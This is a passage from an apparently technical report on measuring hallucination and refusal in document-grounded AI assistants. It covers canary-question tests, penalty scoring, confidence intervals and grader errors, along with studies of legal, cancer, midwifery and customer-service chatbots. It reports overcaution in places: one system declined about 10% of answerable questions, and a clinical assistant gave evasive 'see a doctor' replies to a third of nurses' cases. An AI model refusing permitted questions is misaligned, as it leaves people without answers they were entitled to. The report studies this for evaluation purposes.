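|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 28.6% |
| Declined | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Right, of questions answered | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 34.0% |
| Canary trials answered | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% | not counted |

The documents made the largest difference. Without them, GPT-5.4 gave a wrong answer to about 55% of the questions, compared with 2% to 3% for the three RAG systems. Those systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they behaved very differently when the documents had no answer.

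Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, although its prompt told it to rely on the documents and gave it a phrase for declining. OpenAI's system had the same prompt and answered 12. CustomGPT.ai's system never received the instruction to decline, because the platform doesn't accept such an instruction with each request. The team noticed this only afterwards. The system still answered only 9, so its refusals reflect the product's own settings.

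CustomGPT.ai's system also declined 289 times when the pages did contain the answer, which is about 10% of those trials. OpenAI's system did so in about 2%, calculated from the published rates. In 258 of the 289 cases, CustomGPT.ai's system returned no citations, so the search had probably found nothing. At most 31 cases were over-abstention, and the remedy for the others is a better search rather than a softer instruction.

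### How the penalty changes the ranking

Gemini answered the largest share of all questions correctly, and CustomGPT.ai the smallest. Do Rosario and colleagues also scored the systems with the penalty rule, which deducts k points for a wrong answer and none for a refusal. They added their own rule, which deducts k points for any answer to a canary, even a correct one.

The first number in each cell below is the published score per question. The second is the score without the added rule, calculated from the published counts.

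| Penalty k | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 / 0.929 | 0.916 / 0.938 | 0.840 / 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.904 / 0.910 | 0.875 / 0.908 | 0.815 / 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.862 / 0.872 | 0.793 / 0.848 | 0.767 / 0.777 |
| 9 | 0.757 / 0.777 | 0.588 / 0.698 | 0.645 / 0.665 |

OpenAI's system overtakes Gemini with or without the added rule, because it answered 1.9% of the questions wrongly and Gemini 3.0%. Without the rule, it does so once k reaches about 1.8. CustomGPT.ai's system is ahead of Gemini at k = 9 with the rule, but without it k would have to be about 13. The published difference between CustomGPT.ai's system and Gemini at k = 4 could easily be due to chance.

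The added rule matters so much because Gemini's canary answers were often right. Of the 53, 33 were correct, and Gemini lost points for all of them. Those answers came from its training, not from the documents. A customer asking about a public fact would have been glad of them, but Gemini can't have learned in training how soon the dishwasher maker's engineers visit. If it answers that question when the service page is missing, it has to guess.

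Even on public facts, 20 of the 53 canary answers were wrong (38%), compared with about 2% of Gemini's other answers. Because they tested only public facts, Do Rosario and colleagues present the danger on private documents as a hypothesis. A model may decline more readily when it knows nothing about a subject. But the baseline result gives little reason to expect this, since GPT-5.4 without documents gave wrong answers more than three times as often as it declined.

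An operator that promises customers answers from its own documents should use the added rule. An operator that accepts correct answers from any source should use the ordinary penalty and count the model's answers from memory separately.

The systems ran on different models, so the study compares whole products and can't show whether the search, the model or the settings caused a difference. Request limits kept the team from using Google's larger Pro model. The test collection, with one page per question, is also much tidier than what most companies have. The authors' employer had an interest in the result, although its product doesn't lead at any penalty and the authors published the logs for others to check. The product's most favorable result, passing Gemini at k = 9, depends on a rule the authors chose.

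### How many questions a test needs

A perfect score on 100 independent questions doesn't rule out a failure rate of 3%, because a system with that rate would still answer them all correctly about 5% of the time (0.97^100). For a system with a 1% failure rate, it takes about 300 questions to bring the chance of a perfect score down to 5%.

The usual error bar for a measured failure rate p on n questions, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unsuitable here because it shrinks to nothing when a test finds no failures. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, it was also too narrow on small tests. At 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

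If a fraction p of n randomly sampled test answers contain factual errors, the Wilson score interval for the system's error rate is ( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For CustomGPT.ai's 9 canary answers in 54 trials, p is 0.167 and the interval runs from 9% to 29%.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the 54 trials are 18 questions asked three times, and a system that answers a canary once will usually answer it again. Counted by question, CustomGPT.ai's system answered 3 of 18, an interval of 6% to 39%. Gemini answered all 18 at least twice, an interval of 82% to 100%, so the difference between the two is reliable even with only 18 questions. OpenAI's system answered 4 of 18, which is no evidence that it is worse than CustomGPT.ai's. If the true rates were 17% and 22%, a test would need roughly 800 different canaries per system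 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Ten questions about the same warranty page give less evidence of how well the system works than ten about different pages, because one badly written page can cause all ten to fail.

Comparing versions on the same questions helps because the operator can ignore every question on which the versions did equally well. In the invented test, the filter alone delivered 24 wrong answers at 75% coverage, and the filter and instruction together delivered 18. If both versions answered the same 12 questions wrongly, 12 other errors occurred only with the filter alone and 6 only with the instruction added. Eighteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 24% of the time, so 400 questions are too few to show that adding the instruction helped.

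### Errors in the grading

A faulty grader can change a ranking more than any difference between the systems. Before their main run, Do Rosario and colleagues tried their test on 107 hard questions and found that the model that separated answers from refusals had been failing without an error message. The fallback setting would have counted every refusal as a wrong answer, which at k = 4 would have cut CustomGPT.ai's score from 0.77 to about 0.32 and put Gemini first. Checking a few dozen refusals by hand should reveal such a fault.

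Krishnan (2025), in *Beyond Component Strength*, describes a similar case in a small study. Two versions of a system replied "I don't have enough information" to ten of 25 questions. One version's checker labelled these replies "abstained" and the other's labelled them "unsupported", so the second version appeared to hallucinate 40% of the time. Krishnan also reports that refusals fell from 40% to 2% in a version with every feature enabled. That version used the second kind of checker and also shows a 40% hallucination rate, so the checker may have labelled some refusals "unsupported".

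Some replies look like refusals but contain a false statement. When Thakur and colleagues asked about copper horse armor, which the game had added after the cut-off date, one model replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give no protection. A support assistant might tell the owner of a new dishwasher that the model doesn't exist. These denials need a separate label in grading. In DeclineCraft, counting them as refusals changed the findings about newer models and about reasoning before answering. The model that labelled the replies agreed with the majority of three people on 96% of a sample of 70, and most disagreements were about replies that began as a refusal and ended as a denial.

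Using several judges doesn't remove every bias. In the commercial comparison, usage limits left some answers with only two judges, and a designated judge decided ties. When the team added the missing votes, 12 grades changed, 10 of them in favour of CustomGPT.ai's system. The study reports how often the judges agreed with one another, but not how often people agreed with them. Short factual answers are easy to grade, but the systems' accuracy differed by only one point, so wrongly rejecting 1% of one system's correct answers could have changed their ranking.

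An operator can correct for a judge's known error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. A system that is right 90% of the time will then measure 84%, and one that is right half the time will measure 60%. The judge makes the good system look worse and the poor one look better.

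People have to label a sample of answers to estimate q₀ and q₁. In one example with a judge like this one, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled answers to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. If the judge is hardly better than chance, the fraction's denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable.

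### Retesting after a change

Changing the model requires rerunning all the tests, because the scorer may rate the new model's answers differently and a newer model won't necessarily be better at declining when it should. Across 27 models, Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct refusals and either release date or size. Vendors can also change the model behind a product, so Do Rosario and colleagues checked CustomGPT.ai's model setting before every run and stopped if it had changed.

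Changes to the search also need testing, with unanswerable questions included. When Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more searches, correct refusals fell significantly in 30 of 40 set-ups. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 68.5% to 69.3%, so a test without unanswerable questions would have shown a slight improvement and missed the drop in correct refusals.

When the documents change, the operator has to check the test questions before running them again. For example, a new page on worktop heights makes a question about fitting the D40 under a worktop answerable, so a refusal that used to be correct becomes an error. Settings chosen for one collection may work badly on another. Peng and colleagues tried 27 combinations of search components and models and found that none was best on every collection.

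A new threshold needs no new answers, only a recount of the saved scores on questions that weren't used to choose it.

Some results will change between runs of the same system. In the commercial comparison, between 1% and 3% of outcomes differed from one repeat to the next, which would be 4 to 12 questions in a test of 400. Running the unchanged system twice shows how large a difference the operator should ignore.

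## Results in legal, medical and customer-service systems

Published tests of legal, medical and customer-service systems rarely compare all four versions needed to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the filter: neither, instruction only, filter only, and both. Most compare finished products or change only one part, such as the document collection. The tests also define errors differently, so a lower error rate in one field doesn't mean its systems are safer. Results are hard to compare within medicine too. In the scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, only 5 of the 21 sources were empirical, and the sources differed too much to combine their results.

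### Commercial legal research tools

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Vendors of legal research software soon offered assistants that search a legal database before answering, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They registered 202 questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as an error if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the question or gave a correct answer without citations.

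| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Error | Errors among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It slightly overstates the delivered error rate, because the correct answers without citations also reached the user.

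Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI made errors on about the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not court decisions or statutes. This narrow collection reduced its coverage, and almost half of its complete answers were still wrong.

GPT-4, answering from memory, made more errors than any of the three tools. But Magesh and colleagues had instructed it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which would discourage it from declining to answer. When they counted only direct responses, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The vendors publish few technical details, so the study can't show how much the search, the instructions or any later checks contributed.

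Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI's answers had averaged 350 words with the same number of errors per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained an error, instead of 21%. Length therefore explains less than half of the gap between the two systems' error rates.

### Invented citations and misused ones

LexisNexis promises only that the linked document exists. Magesh and colleagues found several other ways a citation can be wrong, and each needs a different check.

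| Fault | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited text doesn't exist | Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of a bankruptcy rule that isn't in the rule | Looking up the text |
| The source exists but doesn't back the claim | The same tool stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Robers v. United States* | A support score |
| One passage backs the claim but the whole decision doesn't | Lexis+ AI said that Missouri bans sleeping on state land and cited the decision that struck down the ban | A scorer that reads the whole decision |
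| The source backs the claim but the law has changed | Lexis+ AI applied an abortion test that the Supreme Court had abandoned, citing a real case that described it | A record of overruled decisions |

The abortion example comes from a trial before the main test, so it isn't counted in the error rates. As with the outdated brochure, the answer matches a source that is out of date, so a support scorer would pass it.

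Invented cases are the easiest of these faults to find, because a search for the name returns nothing. A lawyer can find a misused case only by reading it and judging whether it still applies. Magesh and colleagues consider misused cases potentially more dangerous because they are harder to find.

A badly designed filter can make such errors even harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool adds citations after it has written the answer and leaves out those that Westlaw's database marks as bad law. If so, it removes the citation that would have alerted the lawyer but keeps the claim, which it should also have removed or flagged.

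### Legal systems in 2026

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight experimental systems in August 2026. Each combined one of two search methods with one of four models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counted as faulty if the evidence contradicted or did not support at least one of its claims.

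The team then repeated the test with six of the systems and 142 new questions written by a legal expert, half on each law. The table gives the share of faulty answers. Keyword search matches words, and semantic search compares meanings.

| System | GDPR | Civil code | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
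| Semantic search, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| Keyword search, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Semantic search, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Keyword search, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Semantic search, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

With keyword search, GPT-5 was the best system on the first set of civil code questions but tied for second worst on the expert's. Das and colleagues conclude that the systems rank consistently on both sets, but that holds for Llama, which did badly throughout, and not for GPT-5. An operator who chose a system based on the first set alone could easily have chosen the wrong one.

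The percentages are also doubtful. The study gives a second, strict rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. The ordinary rate includes those claims too, so the strict rate should never be higher, but it is in 10 of the 28 published pairs. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the ordinary rate is 8.3% and the strict rate is 16.6%. The two rates may have been measured against different reference texts. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that the best systems err in less than 10% of responses is poorly supported.

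About 61% of the faulty answers in the first set had only one bad claim (calculated from the published counts). In answers about the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search made an average of 18 claims per answer, so withholding a whole answer for one bad claim would usually discard more than a dozen good ones. Editing the answer would keep most of the good claims, provided exceptions stayed attached to their rules.

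On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems had their highest error rate when the question contained a false premise. One such question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though it has no such requirement. Only two systems had their highest error rate on false-premise questions about the civil code. Magesh and colleagues had instead found that accuracy was highest on false-premise questions, but for those questions they also counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned finding no relevant sources.

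Every system in the 2026 study received documents, so the study gives no error rate without them. It also doesn't report the share of questions left unanswered, and it didn't vary the prompt. It tested no commercial products, so it can't show whether the tools that lawyers buy have improved since 2024.

### Cancer questions and a vetted source

A Japanese study of cancer information shows the effect of the document collection much more clearly. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built chatbots on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Some searched the patient website of Japan's National Cancer Center, some used the top Google results, and some had no documents. All were given the same instruction to use the supplied context and admit when they didn't know, so the study isolates the effect of the choice of documents rather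 than that of the instruction. It did not filter the answers.

The researchers asked 62 questions, half of which had answers on the cancer website. They counted an answer as an error if it contained false or unfounded content that could cause medical harm, such as the name of a hospital that doesn't exist. They put vague answers that posed little risk in a separate group. The error rates below are calculated from the published counts.

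| Documents | Model | Questions answered | Errors | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website | GPT-4 | 22 of 62 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer website | GPT-3.5 | 30 of 62 | 2 | 7% |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 30 of 62 | 8 | 27% |
| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 50 of 62 | 14 | 28% |
| None | Both models | 124 of 124 | 48 | 39% |

Both chatbots that used the cancer website declined to answer all 31 questions that the site didn't cover. Of the 31 questions that the site did cover, GPT-4 declined 9 and GPT-3.5 declined one. The study doesn't show whether the search missed the right page in those cases or the model declined despite having it.

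The Google chatbots did badly on the questions that the website didn't cover. Nishisako and colleagues report error rates of 19% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5, but these are shares of all 31 questions, including those the chatbots declined to answer. GPT-4 answered 16 and got 6 wrong (38%), and GPT-3.5 answered 22 and got 11 wrong (50%). Chatbots without documents got 39% wrong over the whole test. For these questions, at least, documents of mixed quality seem to have been little better than none.

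Finding no errors in 22 answers is encouraging, but the Wilson interval for the true error rate extends to 15%. The researchers also wrote the 31 covered questions from the website's own content. Real patients word their questions less neatly, so the search would probably miss more relevant pages.

The chatbots without documents answered every question, even though their prompt also instructed them to say when they couldn't answer. When Hintsanen tested GPT-4o without context under a similar instruction, it declined all 100 questions.

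### An assistant for midwives

The cancer chatbots were most accurate when they often declined to answer. But a nurse treating a patient may need an answer, and a reply that only says "see a doctor" can be useless if no doctor is nearby.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on an Android device without an internet connection. The assistant searches 87 clinical guideline documents, puts the three best passages in the prompt and has a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, write an answer with citations. It is a prototype that nurses have not yet used in their work. Language models graded the answers, and no clinician has reviewed the grades.

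With the original prompt, the assistant avoided answering 32.7% of 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Ren rewrote the prompt to address the user as a clinician and to require concrete first steps before any advice to refer the patient. The share of evasive answers fell to 3.2%, and coverage of the key facts rose from 14% to 28%. But the share of potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%.

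With the new prompt, about 92 more cases received a real answer, and about 9 more answers were potentially harmful. If none of the evasive replies was harmful, the share of real answers that were potentially harmful fell from about 19% to 16%. But an evasive reply in an emergency can also do harm, so this calculation may overstate the improvement.

The documents did not improve the answers on average. With the new prompt, the model covered 33% of the key facts without documents and 28% with them, and about 16% of its answers were harmful either way. Ren keeps the search mainly because citations let a nurse check the advice and because the guidelines contain local details that the model may lack.

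The choice of model mattered more for safety. Gemma 3n, another model of the same size, covered more key facts than Gemma 4 but gave 11 dangerous answers under the new prompt. One of these gave a penicillin dose for syphilis that was about a tenth of the right amount. Gemma 4 gave one answer that the judge rated dangerous, but a second model classified that rating as a false alarm.

Ren gave the models relevant guideline passages for 2,989 questions to measure how closely their answers kept to the sources. Lynx, a model trained to detect unsupported statements, flagged suspect answers. The paper reports a precision of 0.36 to 0.57 for Lynx, so roughly half of its flags were wrong. Many of the wrong flags were on answers that omitted information or declined to respond, which did not make them unsupported.

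GPT-5 then reread every flagged answer and kept only contradictions and unsupported additions. With Gemma 4 and the original prompt, it confirmed 79 flags and rejected 90 as omissions or refusals. With the new prompt, it confirmed 99 and rejected 33. These counts imply that Lynx's precision was higher than the paper states, reaching 0.75 with the new prompt, unless the table omits more than a small number of unclear cases.

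The assistant's final version had an error rate of 3.3% based on confirmed flags, but the second pass covered only flagged answers. When GPT-5 read samples of 50 answers that Lynx had passed, it found enough unsupported statements to raise the estimate to 23%. Ren distrusts that figure because GPT-5 counted correct medical details as errors if they weren't in the three passages. Those details are still unsupported, so which figure is better depends on whether the operator objects to correct details from outside the passages.

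Lynx and GPT-5 only evaluated the assistant and didn't screen its answers before delivery. Neither could run on the device, because the Lynx version used has 70 billion parameters and GPT-5 needs a connection.

A much simpler filter suits tasks where the prompt contains every fact the model may use. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that writes three-sentence summaries and rejects any with a number it can't trace to the prompt. This stops invented readings but not the misinterpretation of real ones. The paper also mentions compulsory web checks, which the hospital system doesn't use. The developers of an earlier system reported that these checks cut errors from about 10% to 3% but made responses take three to five times as long.

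### Customer service

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement that a passenger could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. It ordered Air Canada to pay him C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it, so a support check that compared the two should have caught the error.

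If each correct answer saves an airline C$5, this wrong answer cost as much as 162 correct ones save. Most wrong answers never reach a tribunal. If one in a hundred led to such a payment, the average cost would be about C$8 per wrong answer, and k would be about 1.6. Staff time, legal fees and lost customers would raise both.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from a chatbot that helps consumers in India with complaints against companies. It answers legal questions about many industries, so its task is harder than explaining one firm's policies. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, compared five versions built on Llama 3.1 8B, all of which searched a legal collection:

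- The basic version only searches and answers.
- The instructed version also has a prompt that tells the model to stay within the retrieved text and not to speculate.
- The edited version adds an extra model call that corrects the instructed version's answer.
- The fact-checked version splits the instructed version's answer into claims, checks each one and rewrites the answer.
- The divided version gives separate roles, such as receptionist and lawyer, to different model calls.

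Another model played the customer in 30 conversations with each version. A statement counted as an error if the detector rated it both unsupported and serious.

| Version | Errors per reply, all replies | Errors per reply, average of conversations | Conversations with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.82 | 0.79 | 18 of 30 |
| Instructed | 0.77 | 0.89 | 19 of 30 |
| Edited | 0.45 | 0.47 | 17 of 30 |
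| Fact-checked | 0.59 | 0.59 | 15 of 30 |
| Divided | 0.42 | 0.43 | 14 of 30 |

The instruction alone made no consistent difference. Errors per reply fell slightly when averaged across all replies but rose when each conversation counted equally. Anaokar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every strategy did better than the basic version.

Editing reduced errors from 0.77 to 0.45, which is a fair estimate of its effect because the edited and instructed versions differ only in that step. But 17 of 30 conversations still had at least one error, compared with 19 before. Editing seems to have reduced the number of errors within bad conversations more than it increased the number of error-free ones. With 30 conversations per version, even the difference between 14 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

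The detector adds uncertainty. When people checked its flags on real conversations, only about 54% were right. It caught 81% of the errors when it ran on Llama and 94% on GPT-4o-mini. It also looks for the same faults as the editing prompt, so it may overstate how much the editing helped. The errors it missed included a false address for an Air India office, the kind of detail a customer would act on.

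HHEM and LettuceDetect, two of the support scorers described earlier, did worse on the same conversations, with precision of 28% and 31%. They flagged polite offers of help and questions to the customer, which no document could support. An operator should remove such sentences before scoring an answer, or many friendly replies will fail the check.

The study doesn't report how often the chatbots declined, so it can't show whether the better versions answered fewer questions.

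### Why company policies suit restriction better than case law

In customer service, an answer supported by the supplied text is likely to be true because the company sets the terms. If the current warranty page says the D40's warranty lasts three years, that is how long it lasts. In law, an answer can be clearly supported by a court decision and still be wrong because the decision is no longer the law.

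Unlike a company that can delete its old brochure, a legal database has to keep overruled decisions, because lawyers need them to follow how the law developed and to handle older disputes. Searches will therefore keep returning text that is relevant and clearly written but out of date, so the system needs separate information about which decisions still apply.

Many legal questions also need several sources. A search that finds any given document 90% of the time will usually find the single page needed to answer a warranty question. A legal question might need a statute, the leading case, a later case that limits it and a local rule. If the searches succeed independently, they will find all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The missing document may be the one that reverses the answer, and the model cannot tell this from the other three. A new legal question may have no document that settles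 it.

A closed collection makes gaps easier to recognise. The cancer chatbots declined every question beyond the scope of their website because the site had nothing on those subjects. Legal databases contain something related to almost any question, so a model is more likely to find a plausible but wrong basis for an answer.

Medicine has both kinds of task, since explaining a patient website is close to explaining a warranty, while advising on a particular patient is more like legal research. In one of Ren's examples, two questions described the same pregnant patient, one using "severe nausea" and the other the medical term "hyperemesis gravidarum". The first search returned a passage that named suitable drugs. The second returned a definition and a student exercise, so the second answer was vague. The guidelines also contradicted one another in places.

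Restricting a model to a closed collection doesn't stop it from adding unsupported claims. The systems that Das and colleagues tested on the GDPR, a single law, gave faulty answers to between 20% and 48% of the first set of questions. Their standard was stricter than the cancer study's, since they failed an answer for one unsupported claim, even a harmless one. They also allowed much longer answers than a warranty assistant needs to give.

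Answering some customer questions also resembles legal research. Whether a customer without a receipt can return a discounted dishwasher bought abroad may depend on three policies written by different departments. Unlike a lawyer, the company can write one page that answers the question and add it to the collection.
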